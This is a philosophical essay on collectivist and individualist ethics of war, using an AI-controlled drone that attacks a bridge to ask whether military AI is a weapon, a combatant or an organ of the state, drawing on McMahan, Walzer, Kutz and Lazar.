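# Collectivist ethics of war and military AI as an organ of the state

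## Who acts in war, and what counts as a weapon

The ethics of war asks when a political community may go to war and what its fighters may do once it has. Philosophers disagree about who acts in a war. Individualists hold that only persons fight and kill, and that each person's rights depend on what that person has done. Collectivists hold that a war is the act of a state or a people, which soldiers carry out on its behalf. Armed forces now use AI to find targets and, in some cases, to attack them. If soldiers can act for a state, perhaps a machine can too, and some of the moral questions people ask about soldiers would then apply to the state that sent the machine.

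### Three ways to strike a bridge

State A invades state B because it wants B's land. B's soldiers hold a bridge on the invasion route, and A's forces destroy it and kill everyone on it. They could do this in three ways. A pilot could fly to the bridge and bomb it. An operator could aim and fire a missile at it from a distance. Or a commander could launch an armed drone controlled by an AI, with instructions to stop B's army from crossing the river. The AI then picks this bridge out of several, plans its route and attacks, and no human chooses the target. In all three cases the same soldiers die and no civilian is harmed.

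In the pilot case, it seems easy to say who killed the soldiers. The missile case is hardly different, because nobody would blame the missile for their deaths. The drone case is harder because the commander launched the drone but the AI chose the bridge, and the AI may be no more fit for blame than the missile. In all these cases, a collectivist can also say that state A killed the soldiers.

Whether anybody wronged the soldiers is a separate question, since one person can kill another without wronging him, as when a victim kills her would-be murderer in self-defence. Before the invasion reached the bridge, somebody should surely have asked whether it was just. It is unclear whether the AI resembles the pilot, who could have asked and refused to fly, or the missile, which could not. It is also unclear whether the duty to ask falls on those who carry out a war or only on those who order it.

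### A just war and a just fight

Just war theory separates the justice of going to war (*jus ad bellum*) from justice in fighting it (*jus in bello*). Seth Lazar's entry *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the traditional conditions for each. A state that goes to war needs a just cause, meaning a wrong or threat of the kind that can justify war. It also needs legitimate authority, the right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality, and necessity, meaning that there is no less harmful way to reach its end. A fails the first condition, because wanting land is not a just cause. In the fighting itself, each side must aim only at military objectives, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means feasible. Lazar treats only necessity and proportionality as strictly required, and the other conditions as helping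 to determine whether those two are met.

On the traditional reading, A's attack on the bridge breaks none of the rules of fighting, although A's war is unjust. The pilot is an unjust combatant, the usual term for a fighter on a side whose war is unjust. According to the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, she still has the same rights and liabilities as the soldiers she bombs, as long as she follows the rules of conduct. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace the best-known modern defence of this doctrine to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who holds that the cause of a war is the state's business and not the soldier's.

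The argument over equality is largely about liability. A person is liable to attack if she has lost her right not to be attacked, so that the attack does not wrong her. Liability is narrower than justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that killing someone who is not liable may still be permissible when the good at stake is very great, but the killer then wrongs her by overriding a right she still has. The question on the bridge is whether B's soldiers, who have only defended their country, have lost that right. Walzer thinks they lost it by becoming fighters. Jeff McMahan, his most influential individualist critic, thinks that only people responsible for a threat of unjust harm lose it, so the pilot would be liable but the soldiers on the bridge would not.

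If Walzer is right, the pilot may bomb the bridge, but B's soldiers need not let her. Someone with a permission (philosophers also say a privilege) has no duty to refrain. A claim right gives somebody else a duty towards its holder, in this case a duty not to get in her way. Barry and Christie point out that Walzer's combatants hold only the permission, which is how the doctrine can be true of both sides at once. The pilot may bomb, B's gunners may shoot her down, and neither wrongs the other. If each side had a claim right to attack, each would have a duty to let the other succeed, which makes no sense in a battle. Walzer's critics find his version unstable because they hold that a person who is liable to attack loses the right to defend herself against it, so she must have both immunity and that right, or neither.

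The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives combatants a "right" to take part directly in hostilities, and under its preamble the rules apply whatever causes the parties espouse. These provisions seem to write moral equality into law, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* also records a more cautious reading by the legal scholar Adil Haque, on which joining an unjust war is not a crime under international law but is not strictly legal either. Even if the law did permit it, that would not settle whether it is morally permissible.

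### Two distinctions that people run together

Lazar classifies these views using two independent distinctions, so they don't divide simply into collectivists who defend the soldier and individualists who accuse her.

One dispute is about whether the same moral rules govern killing in war and killing outside it. Reductivists think that the same sort of thing must justify both. Exceptionalists think that some features of war, such as its scale, the existence of a law of armed conflict, or the fact that the parties are organised groups, can justify killing that nothing would justify elsewhere. If A's army were instead an armed gang that shot the guards at a farm's gate because it wanted the farm, nobody would call the gang and the guards moral equals. A reductivist says the same about the bridge, while an exceptionalist must identify a feature of war that makes the comparison fail.

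The other distinction concerns agents and what matters about them. Lazar splits it in two:

- Descriptive individualists think that any act which looks like a group's act comes down to the acts of its members. Descriptive collectivists think that some acts, such as waging war, are irreducibly acts of a group.
- Evaluative individualists think that a group matters morally only through what it does for the well-being of its members. Evaluative collectivists think that it can matter beyond that.

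Whether a state can act is a separate question from whether its survival matters beyond the lives of its people. "A attacked the bridge" might be shorthand for what ministers, officers, mechanics and a pilot did, or it might report an act that no such list captures. Either view is compatible with thinking that B's survival as a political community has no value apart from the lives of the people in it, so one can easily be a collectivist about action and an individualist about value. Lazar leans that way: he doubts that groups have interests apart from their members', but he suspects that breaking collective acts down into individual ones requires contortions that may not be worth the trouble. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who rejected collective action altogether. Lewis argued soon after the Second World War that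 only individuals act and answer for what they do, and that talk of collective agency is at most a shorthand.

The idea that a state acts through its military AI belongs to the descriptive half, because it is a claim about whose act the drone's attack was. Someone could accept it and still think that states have value only to the people who live in them.

Reductive individualism combines one side of each distinction: the moral rules for killing are the same in war as outside it, and they apply to individual persons. McMahan holds this view and rejects moral equality, while Walzer and the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defend moral equality by appealing to collective action. Many others combine the positions differently.

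| | Defends moral equality | Rejects moral equality |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Hurka, Benbaji | McMahan |
| Collectivist | Walzer, Kutz | Bazargan, Zohar |

Thomas Hurka argues that volunteers on both sides freely accept a status in which the enemy may kill them. Yitzhak Benbaji compares soldiers to boxers, who give up their right not to be hit when they step into the ring. Both arguments rest on what individuals have agreed to, and neither appeals to the agency of groups. On the collectivist side, Saba Bazargan holds that soldiers who share an intention to do their part in an unjust war can be liable even if they contribute nothing to it, so membership of the group makes their position worse.

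Barry and Christie class Benbaji as an individualist, and Lazar classes him as an exceptionalist, so a person can think that war has special rules without thinking that states are what fight it. Bazargan's position is nearly the reverse, since he is a collectivist about war but his account resembles the ordinary criminal law on accomplices.

Noam Zohar's place in the table is open to dispute. Lazar's entry lists him among the philosophers who looked for a firmer basis for combatant equality, but Barry and Christie count him as a critic of it. The passages they quote support their reading. In them, Zohar argues that defenders may kill morally innocent enemy soldiers because those soldiers belong to an aggressor nation. This argument would justify killing only by the defending side.

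Even if the state acts through the pilot, we need a further premise to conclude that the pilot may kill. The same is true of the drone.

### Weapon, combatant, organ of the state

How close is the drone to what armed forces have in late 2026? *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military uses that range from sorting intelligence and nominating targets, to guiding a weapon over the last stretch when its link to the operator fails, to fully autonomous weapons, swarms and logistics. The most visible system, the US forces' Maven Smart System, has an advisory role. It detects objects in drone video, satellite images and other data, marks potential targets and proposes a weapon for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An American vice admiral put its capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.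 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official for the number of users in its title. A Pentagon official also said, in Haqqin.az's *У Пентагона новая доктрина*, that the department's AI does not select and engage targets autonomously, though its revised doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action under human supervision. Activists in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places but not widely deployed. Outsiders can check little of this because public information often doesn't make clear how much humans were involved in a given attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes.

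So the drone at the bridge is at the edge of present practice. Officials would call it an autonomous weapon system, which the US Department of Defense defines as any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. States have worked on a similar definition under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, so the drone would still count despite the commander's instruction about the river.

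These definitions assume that the systems are weapons rather than combatants, and a philosopher would want an argument for this. A weapon is a thing that somebody uses to do harm. Any permissions and duties belong to its user. A combatant is a participant in war who has permissions and duties, and whom the enemy may attack. Selecting and engaging targets does not distinguish weapons from combatants, because soldiers do it too. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the American definition, combined with the military habit of treating an army as a system of systems, could cover individual human soldiers. They exclude soldiers by adding the words "machine-based" to the definition.

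That repairs the definition. Lundgren and Wood say they want the repair because calling a soldier a weapon misrepresents her agency and her responsibility. Agency, for them, includes the ability to take responsibility for genuine choices, whereas they say machines only execute processes. If this is right, the ability to take responsibility distinguishes a combatant from a weapon, and the drone is a weapon however sophisticated its choice of bridge. But they are trying to produce a workable definition and offer little argument for the claim about machines, which they qualify in one place with "so far".

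Whether the drone is a weapon or a combatant affects the moral questions B's gunners face. If it is a weapon, they destroy an object when they shoot it down, and the question of liability doesn't arise because the drone had no rights that it could lose. The people they may attack are the ones behind it. If the drone were a combatant, the gunners would have to ask whether it can surrender and what they owe it if it does.

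Legal duties also depend on whether a military AI counts as a weapon or a combatant. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* notes that current law places these duties on states and individuals, not on machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a state must review a new weapon for legality before using it, whereas it trains a soldier and expects her to obey the law herself. When something goes wrong, a combatant can answer for her own conduct, but someone else must answer for a weapon. States have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, but this does not establish who should be accountable for what an AI does.

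In the international law of state responsibility, an "organ of the state" is a person or body through which a state acts, so that its official conduct counts as the state's own. Calling the attacker an organ of A establishes that the attack was A's act and that A must answer for it, but not whether the organ may be attacked or has duties of its own. The pilot is both an organ of A and a combatant, and she can stand trial for what she does in the air. A's finance ministry is an organ but not a combatant, and the missile is a weapon that an organ uses.

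## The individualist view: only responsible persons can be liable

Reductive individualists would judge the attack on the bridge by asking what each person involved has done, and whether that person has lost any rights by doing it. They would not treat state A as an agent.

In *Just War*, McMahan imagines that Canada invades the United States and cuts the federal government off from its citizens, and that militias in Montana resist on their own. Nobody with authority has taken the country to war, yet the militias seem to be fighting a just war. Individualists can explain this easily, because each militia member has a right to defend herself and her neighbours and may exercise it alongside other people. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) treats all justified warfare as individuals acting together on their rights of defence against a common threat.

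Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe are the other leading defenders of this approach. According to Underwood's thesis *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019), all three philosophers reject a special morality of war, tie liability to responsibility, and think that intentional killing in war is permissible only if the victim is liable or the killing is a substantially lesser evil. According to McMahan's *Individual Liability in War* (2012), Fabre applies this even within a single army, holding that a soldier may kill his own officer in self-defence when the officer's order is unjust.

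### From the murderer to the pilot

Suppose a murderer is killing a group of innocent people and a police officer can stop him only by shooting him. She takes aim, but he shoots her first. Barry and Christie report that, for McMahan, the officer did nothing to make herself liable, even though she was about to kill the murderer, so he is responsible for one more wrongful death.

The argument about war has the same structure:

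1. A person is liable to defensive attack only if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm.
2. Defenders who fight a just war by permissible means are not responsible for any such threat.
3. So they are not liable, and invaders who kill them wrong them.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, defines an unjust threat as a threat of harm that would wrong the victim because she is not liable to it. This can look circular, because B's soldiers threaten the pilot justly only if she is liable, and she is liable only if she threatens them unjustly. We can break the circle by asking who started the conflict. Before the invasion, B's soldiers threatened nobody, so they had not lost their right against attack, even on Walzer's view, which ties liability to being dangerous. McMahan points out that it would be strange if they lost this right by mobilising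 to defend themselves, since an aggressor could then make its attack permissible by giving its victims enough warning to pick up their weapons.

Walzer accepts that a bank robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun commits murder. He treats soldiers differently because the state coerces and deceives them, and because fighting is their legal duty. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates these pressures, but his main reply is that they are excuses. They might free the pilot from blame for bombing the bridge, but they don't make the bombing permissible.

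The best defence of the pilot that McMahan considers is that courts and armies do a lot of good, and could not function if each official carried out only the decisions she agreed with. So perhaps the pilot should leave the decision about war to those whose job it is. McMahan agrees that people sometimes have to take part in injustice for the sake of a just institution, for instance by enforcing an unjust law. But he denies that a court official could permissibly execute someone she knew to be innocent, and he thinks killing people who are only defending their country is wrong in the same way. A soldier therefore has strong reasons to find out whether her war is just before she kills strangers in it.

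McMahan also denies that the pilot can follow the rules of fighting, though she seemed to on the traditional reading. An attack is proportionate only if its good effects are important enough to justify the harm. Taking B's land is not a good that A may pursue by killing people, so the attack has no good effect that could justify the deaths on the bridge. But McMahan allows that the pilot could permissibly attack if B's soldiers were about to massacre civilians and A's forces could not prevent this by ending their invasion.

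In this exceptional case the war is unjust but one contribution to it is permissible. The philosopher James Pattison thinks individualists should adopt an "individual-centric approach", on which whether someone may take part depends on whether her own contribution is justified, not on whether the war as a whole is. A gunner on B's side who shelled a village for revenge would be acting wrongly even though B's war is just. Similarly, the commander, the minister and the engineer behind the drone would each need a justification for what they did, and the justice of the war would not be enough.

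This does not mean that A's soldiers should go on trial for fighting. McMahan separates the "deep" morality of war from the laws of war, which he thinks should treat both sides alike. No country could give a whole enemy army fair trials, winners would use the trials for revenge, and soldiers who expected punishment would have a reason not to surrender.

### Responsibility without blame, and threats without responsibility

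McMahan rejects two simpler views, that people are liable whenever they pose an unjust threat and that they are liable only when they deserve blame for posing one. His reasons for rejecting them are relevant to the drone.

McMahan uses the example of the Implacable Pursuer to argue against the simpler view about threats. A villain drugs and kidnaps a woman and implants a device in her brain that makes her hunt you until you are dead. She may be watching in horror, but she can't control her body. McMahan claims that she has not lost her right to life, and that you may not kill her to save yourself, any more than you may kill a bystander. He admits that this conflicts with common sense.

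McMahan then adds the villain, whom he calls the Initiator. The Initiator has had an accident and is in bed on a respirator, unable to call the Pursuer off. You could escape in the Initiator's car, but only by using the battery that powers his respirator. If you must kill one of them, McMahan thinks it should be the Initiator, because he is responsible for the fact that somebody has to die. He is liable even though he no longer poses a threat.

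A person can also be liable without being to blame. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save herself only by blowing up the car with him in it. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive a heavy machine knowing it posed a tiny risk to others. McMahan thinks this makes him liable, because the pedestrian took no such risk with his life. A pilot who sincerely believes false claims about her war is in a similar position, because she is a responsible agent who chose to fly, even though she may be blameless.

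### What follows for the drone

McMahan thought that the Pursuer had little direct relevance to war, because almost all unjust combatants are responsible agents. The same is not true of the combatants in an army that uses autonomous weapons. Barry and Christie list a person whom somebody else controls "like an automaton" among the few threats that McMahan's theory exempts from liability, and the drone is an automaton.

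That depends on what responsible agency requires. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar 2010) summarises McMahan's criteria as some physical and psychological self-control and the capacity for rational choice. On a loose reading, the drone might meet these criteria, since it keeps itself on course and chooses a bridge for reasons that bear on its task. But McMahan also says that an unjust combatant would escape responsibility altogether only if she lacked the capacity for moral agency. He argues in the later paper that a charging tiger cannot violate anyone's rights because morality cannot constrain it. A tiger chooses its prey and its line of attack, so self-control and choice of this kind aren't enough. The drone would have to be able to hold back because the soldiers on the bridge have a right to live. Its engineers may have given it a rule against certain targets, but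 it did not accept that rule as a moral requirement.

So the drone is not liable. This does not protect it, because B's gunners need to show liability only when a target has a right against attack. The Pursuer has such a right, and the drone presumably does not. This assumption is separate from the claim that the drone is not responsible. An AI that had moral standing but no control over what it did would be in the Pursuer's position, and McMahan's theory would then imply, implausibly to many people, that the gunners could not destroy it to save themselves. Nothing about the drone at the bridge suggests that it has moral standing, so they may shoot it down as they would a missile.

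The commander resembles the Initiator. He may be unable to recall the drone once he has launched it, but he is still responsible for the threat, and B's forces could permissibly attack him if this would save the soldiers on the bridge. The same is true of a minister who ordered the invasion. The engineers are more like the gunsmith in Lazar's illustration of the theory, who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he plans to shoot his former boss. She is blameless, but on McMahan's account she is minimally responsible, because she voluntarily contributed to the threat and knew that people misuse guns. Engineers who know that they are building an armed drone for an invasion are more responsible than she is.

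These people also have the duty to assess the cause, since the drone cannot refuse to fly. They have this duty because, like the pilot, they are about to help kill people who may have done nothing wrong. If an AI did have responsible agency, it would have the duty too, and it could become liable by joining an unjust war. The commander would keep his own duty, just as an officer does when he gives orders to a soldier.

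Individualists therefore conclude that the drone is a weapon without claiming that A acts through it. The permissions and duties belong to the people who use the drone, not to the drone itself. McMahan's theory also explains why Lundgren and Wood's contrast between soldiers and machines should matter morally, but it does not show that the contrast will always hold.

### Lazar's dilemma

The most influential objection to the theory concerns how much responsibility makes a person liable. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, describes a choice between a low and a high threshold. If a little responsibility is enough, even A's most inept soldiers are liable, but so are most of its adult civilians, who pay taxes, vote and work in industries that support the war. If it takes a lot, the civilians are not liable, but neither are many of A's soldiers, because they are ignorant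 or frightened or contribute very little. B could then hardly fight a just war without killing people who had kept their rights.

B's soldiers can't solve this by sparing the enemies who are not responsible enough. Lazar notes that they would need to know each opponent's history, beliefs and reasons for fighting, whereas pilots and gunners usually aim at coordinates. The low threshold leads towards total war, while he thinks the high threshold should make individualists "contingent" pacifists, who accept that a just war is possible in theory but oppose every war that anyone is likely to fight.

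McMahan replies that liability comes in degrees. Lazar illustrates the idea with a thief who tries to steal a vase. The owner could break a bottle over his head, which is certain to stop him, or kick him in the shins, which hurts less but might not work. She may use the bottle if he is fully to blame, but she should try the kick if he is responsible yet blameless. McMahan thinks that in the first American war against Iraq, coalition troops could use whatever force they needed against the Republican Guard, who were well-paid volunteers, but may have had to take extra risks to spare conscripts. On this view, a voter's responsibility is so slight that killing her would be wildly disproportionate. It would also do little to stop the war, and B's forces could rarely tell responsible civilians from the others.

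But a conscript may be no more responsible than a voter. An eighteen-year-old who joined the military because the state threatened his family seems less responsible for the invasion than a newspaper owner who campaigned for it. If his responsibility is enough to make killing him proportionate, the newspaper owner's seems enough to make killing her proportionate too.

Frowe mentions that we could separate them by letting responsibility depend partly on how much a person contributes. Someone who culpably makes a negligible contribution might then fall below the threshold. This works well for most taxpayers, but it also exempts soldiers who contribute next to nothing. Underwood instead argues that if somebody must suffer a grave harm, a person with slight responsibility can be liable to all of it when every other way of distributing the harm is worse. B's soldiers have no responsibility for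 the invasion, so it is better for the conscript to die than for them to. The newspaper owner is also more responsible than they are, but she is protected mainly because killing her would not save anybody on the bridge.

Individualists can therefore explain why B should almost never attack civilians, but their explanation depends on what such attacks achieve. This will dissatisfy people who think civilians have firmer protection. Lazar thinks that even a justified war violates some people's rights, but that weightier reasons, including duties to protect loved ones, can sometimes override those rights. In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, McMahan points out that he had already accepted that wars requiring attacks on innocent people can be justified, but only in rare circumstances.

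Autonomous weapons change which part of the dilemma is pressing. If A replaces its conscripts with drones, B can defend the bridge without killing anyone whose responsibility is in doubt. But the people responsible for the attack will more often be civilians, such as the engineers who train and update the targeting software. Two of the facts that protect a voter don't protect these engineers, because their contribution is not negligible and stopping it might make a real difference to the war.

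### An invader who wants only obedience

Another objection is that individualism permits too little defence. McMahan holds that if you could stop someone from bruising you only by killing him, you would have to accept the bruise. Suppose that A will hurt no one in B if B gives up its independence. Losing self-government is much worse than a bruise, but it isn't death, and a citizen could hardly kill someone merely to keep her vote. If B's right to defend itself consists only of its citizens' rights, it is unclear how B could permissibly kill thousands of A's soldiers to stay independent.

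In *Can Reductive Individualists Allow Defence Against Political Aggression?*, Frowe (2015) accepts that sovereignty, by which she means political and territorial integrity, is a non-vital interest. She argues that reductive individualism can still sanction wars of national defence to protect it.

An individualist could use the vase example to defend this. The owner may not kill a thief just to keep her vase, but she may hold on to it. If he then draws a knife, he threatens her life, and she may defend herself. She could have avoided the danger by letting go, so the argument also assumes that she did not have to let go. This seems right, since otherwise an aggressor could take anything short of people's lives by threatening to kill whoever resisted. An army that crosses a border to impose a new government makes that kind of threat. B's soldiers may stand on the bridge to defend their independence,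 and when A attacks them they may fight for their lives.

The premise has limits, however. McMahan suggests that a country might have to give up sovereignty over a few nearly uninhabited islands if it could keep them only by killing a very large number of deceived young conscripts. A collectivist who thinks a political community matters beyond its members' well-being could give more weight to its independence, but even she would probably limit how many conscripts could be killed to keep the islands. If A sent only drones, B could shoot them down even to keep the islands, because no conscripts would die.

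## Collectivist defences of soldiers on both sides

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in the *Social Contract* (Book I, chapter 4) that war is "a relationship between one State and another", in which individuals are enemies "only by accident". They face each other as soldiers, not as men or even as citizens. Collectivists who defend the pilot start from this idea. If the war is between states A and B, she has no personal quarrel with the soldiers on the bridge, and it seems odd to call her their murderer.

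Kutz (2004), in *The Difference Uniforms Make*, explains that Rousseau was arguing for restraint, and wanted to deny victors their traditional right to enslave the people they defeated. In Rousseau's view, the aim of war is to destroy the enemy state, so soldiers may kill defenders who are bearing arms. Once these defenders surrender, they are "simply men once more", and nobody has a right over their lives. Rousseau thought that a state consists in a relation between its citizens' wills, so an enemy can sometimes destroy it without killing any of them.

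Kutz contrasts Rousseau with Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French writer who identified the state with its ruler. On this view, a king's peasants are not at war when he goes to war, just as they don't owe the money he borrows. Soldiers, Kutz says, are then merely the technology that rulers use to settle their disputes, and the pilot would be about as responsible for the invasion as the missile.

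This argument doesn't work once citizens govern themselves, as Rousseau thought they must in any legitimate state. If A is such a state, the pilot helped to authorise the invasion as a citizen, and she is still a citizen when she flies. Kutz compares soldiers in her position to the partners in a business that a court has fined. The fine doesn't punish the partners as individuals, but they can't complain about sharing the cost. So even if Rousseau is right about who is at war, the pilot may share responsibility for it. Walzer and Kutz try to explain why this does not make her a murderer.

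### Walzer: dangerous men

Barry and Christie set out Walzer's argument from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which starts from everyone's right not to be attacked. A soldier loses this right because his state turns him into a threat to other people and he goes along with it. Even if he had few options, Walzer says, he has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". In return he gains a licence to kill enemy soldiers, who have made the same exchange.

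This would explain why the pilot and B's gunners may shoot at each other. But the bank robber is dangerous too, and Walzer counts him as a murderer if he shoots a guard. Walzer distinguishes the two on collectivist grounds, since the pilot represents a political community and the robber acts for himself. He quotes a soldier in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, who says that even if the king's cause is wrong, "our obedience to the king wipes the crime of it out of us". On this view, the pilot is responsible for how she fights but not for the war itself.

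This argument has the advantage of avoiding Lazar's dilemma about how much responsibility makes a person liable. Every soldier has become dangerous and no ordinary civilian has, so B's forces may attack A's most frightened conscript but must spare the newspaper owner who campaigned for the invasion, without having to investigate how responsible either of them is.

Soldiers are not all dangerous in the same way. A clerk asleep in a barracks a hundred miles from the fighting is not threatening anyone. McMahan has objected that if every soldier is a legitimate target, it must be because they belong to the military, not because of what they are doing. This is awkward for Walzer, who condemns terrorists for attacking people because of the group they belong to. Walzer could reply that people choose to join an army, but that is hardly true of conscripts.

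The argument also fits B's soldiers badly, since they are dangerous only because they are resisting an invasion. In *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan argues against Walzer from Walzer's own definition of innocence. Walzer calls people innocent if they have done nothing "that entails the loss of their rights", which seems true of people who are only defending their country.

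Walzer's main reply to McMahan is that war differs from ordinary life. He accepts that McMahan accurately describes how people ordinarily assign responsibility, but thinks this account shows what responsibility in war would be like "if war were a peacetime activity". He says he has no clear intuition about the Implacable Pursuer, except that she is unlikely to appear in the world he knows. McMahan understands him to mean that war makes morality collective, and answers that war changes nothing except how hard it is to find out the facts.

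Walzer is right that examples about robbers and kidnappers can't settle the matter alone, because an exceptionalist thinks they leave out something important. But Walzer has to say what that is, and it can't be fear or ignorance if McMahan is right that these are only excuses. If the missing feature is that the soldier acts for a community, Walzer has to explain why the people on the bridge should lose their rights because of it, and the reply about peacetime doesn't explain this. Lazar (2017) judges in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* that McMahan and his allies have "radically undermined" Walzer's defence of combatant equality.

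### Kutz: doing one's part

Kutz starts with a puzzle about criminal law. In one story, loosely based on a Californian case, Taylor agrees to wait in a car while two friends rob a liquor store. The owner's wife shoots one of the robbers dead, and a court convicts Taylor of murder, although he only sat behind the wheel. In another, the state of Imperioland invades Petrostan for its oil. Sergeant Blue, a volunteer in Imperioland's army, shoots the guards at a refinery building and is then captured. Petrostan cannot try him for murder, because the Geneva Conventions make him a prisoner of war.

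Acting with other people makes Taylor guilty but lets Blue escape punishment. If Blue had shot the guards to rob the refinery office, he would be an ordinary murderer. Kutz says this "ought to be shocking but it is all too familiar".

He thinks both results come from the same facts about acting together. When people share in a project, each bears some responsibility for what the group does, even if they contributed very little. Their link to the result is a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something the group does together. In a case from Northern Ireland, James Maxwell drove ahead of another car to guide it to an inn, where its occupants left a pipe bomb. He didn't know the details of the plan and never saw the bomb. The House of Lords still upheld his conviction for planting it, because he knew he was helping with some kind of terrorist attack.

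Being responsible for one's part in a collective act does not make one responsible for the whole act. A violinist can be proud of her orchestra's performance without thinking that the performance was her achievement. In the same way, Kutz says, a citizen can be ashamed of her country's unjust war without thinking she is personally responsible for it.

War between self-governing peoples is also something that people do together. When the pilot bombs the bridge, she acts as a member of one group towards members of another, and B's dispute is primarily with the group. So B may fight A's soldiers, and after the war prosecute A's leaders and demand reparations. But according to Kutz, B may not punish the pilot as an individual merely for fighting. He calls this protection a "political permission" to use violence.

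Taylor's friends were also a group, so Kutz has to say which groups can give their members this permission. He limits it to groups that use violence for political goals, by which he means creating or restoring a "collective ordering". A group must have enough internal order to make its members obey the laws of war. Its aims must be political, such as national liberation or self-determination, though Kutz also mentions regional autonomy and disputes over resources, and it must have a reasonable prospect of success. If no possible society could realise the group's aims, he thinks its members are engaged in "a deadly solipsistic fantasy" and not in politics.

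Kutz does not require combatants to wear uniforms. He imagines a foreigner called Gray who joins Petrostan's partisans after the invasion. She hides among the population and shows her weapon only in combat, but she qualifies as a combatant because she has joined her will to theirs. He also accepts that a group's status can change during a war. A rebel whom the government captures as a criminal might become a prisoner of war as her comrades win more territory.

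A's air force easily meets these conditions, and the pilot clearly intends to do her part, but it is less clear that the drone could have such an intention.

### Immunity without innocence

Kutz denies that the permission he defends is a moral permission belonging to the individual soldier. He agrees with McMahan that a soldier in an unjust war morally wrongs the people he kills, because "if the end is wrong, the means must be wrong as well."

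Kutz's permission, unlike Walzer's, leaves A's pilot with a duty not to bomb the bridge, because bombing it would wrong the soldiers on it. The permission gives her only an immunity, meaning that B lacks the standing to punish her. B's gunners have the same immunity if A captures them, but they also do nothing wrong when they shoot at her. Kutz therefore gives soldiers on both sides equal immunity from punishment by the enemy, but does not make them morally equal in Walzer's sense.

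Kutz and McMahan differ little in practice, since McMahan also opposes putting ordinary soldiers on trial for fighting. But McMahan's reasons are partly practical. If B could hold fair trials without discouraging A's soldiers from surrendering, much of his case against trials would disappear, although many soldiers would still have good excuses. Kutz thinks it would be unfair for B to try the pilot even then.

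Kutz has two reasons for not resting a soldier's immunity on its good effects. The first is that nobody knows what the effects are. Soldiers may fight with more restraint if they know nobody will punish them for lawful killing, but the same promise may make it easier to recruit them for unjust wars. The second is that a soldier who knew the rules were justified by their overall benefits would always have a reason to ask whether following them would do any good this time. Kutz adds in a footnote that this second reason wouldn't apply to "Robosoldiers", although we would still want an argument for the battle program we gave them.

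Kutz worries that his own argument separates individual and collective responsibility too sharply. The state may have decided to go to war, but the pilot killed the soldiers, so it is unclear why B's claims against A should rule out a claim against her. He therefore adds an argument about what he calls political luck. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, he says, looked like an outrageous act of aggression at the time, but by 2004 it seemed prudent to him. He regarded the invasion of Iraq as a mistake, but expected to change his mind if it led directly to a peaceful and democratic Middle East. Kutz thinks it would be unfair to punish a soldier on the basis of such judgments, because a court has to judge her soon after the war, while opinion about the war may keep changing for decades.

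This argument seems reasonable for wars whose justice people dispute, but it has little to do with collective action. An individualist could accept it as a reason for courts to be cautious. It also depends on the idea that good results can justify a war after the fact, which Kutz takes from Bernard Williams. Williams used the example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family in poverty to paint in Tahiti. Kutz himself suggests we might just say Gauguin was a louse who painted beautiful pictures, and we could equally say that an invasion was unjust and happened to turn out well.

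### Moral alchemy

McMahan accuses Kutz of believing in "moral alchemy". Suppose it would be wrong for any of A's citizens to kill B's soldiers for their land. McMahan can't see how these citizens could make the killing permissible by organising themselves into a state. B's soldiers have a right not to be killed, and this right shouldn't depend on how their attackers are related to one another. Having political goals doesn't make the killing permissible either, since some of these goals, such as wiping out a people to create an ethnically pure society, are evil. McMahan thinks that what matters is whether the goal is just.

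McMahan also argues that if there is no deep moral difference between states and other groups, the same rules should apply to both. If we judge soldiers as we judge Taylor, those who fight for an unjust cause are accomplices to a wrong. If we instead judge Taylor as we judge soldiers, criminals could escape liability by acting together. He says nobody accepts the second option, so he thinks we should rethink the special treatment of unjust combatants.

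Kutz has a good answer to part of the charge of alchemy. He says that the pilot wrongs the soldiers on the bridge, so he doesn't think that A's citizens can take away those soldiers' rights. He invites the misunderstanding by talking about a "privilege to kill", but he only needs to defend the pilot's immunity from punishment.

McMahan denies that political goals can automatically give soldiers immunity. Kutz can reply that the immunity he defends isn't automatic, because it covers only fighting that respects the laws of war and excludes wars that are clearly unjust. Soldiers who massacred civilians could still be punished. These limits deal with McMahan's example of ethnic cleansing. But the exception for clearly unjust wars makes immunity depend on the justice of the goal, at least in extreme cases, which is a large part of McMahan's point.

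Kutz answers the dilemma by accepting a limited version of the option that McMahan thinks nobody accepts. His account is meant to cover violence inside a state, and it can protect organised rebels as well as regular armies. It excludes Taylor because robbing a liquor store isn't a political project.

But some criminals have political projects too. A disciplined cartel might want to govern a province so that nobody will interfere with its business. It has internal order and might well succeed, and governing the province would create a collective order. Kutz could say that the cartel's gunmen are immune from punishment for shooting police officers, which few people would accept. Or he could say that its aims are not really political, but then he seems to be judging whether its cause is decent.

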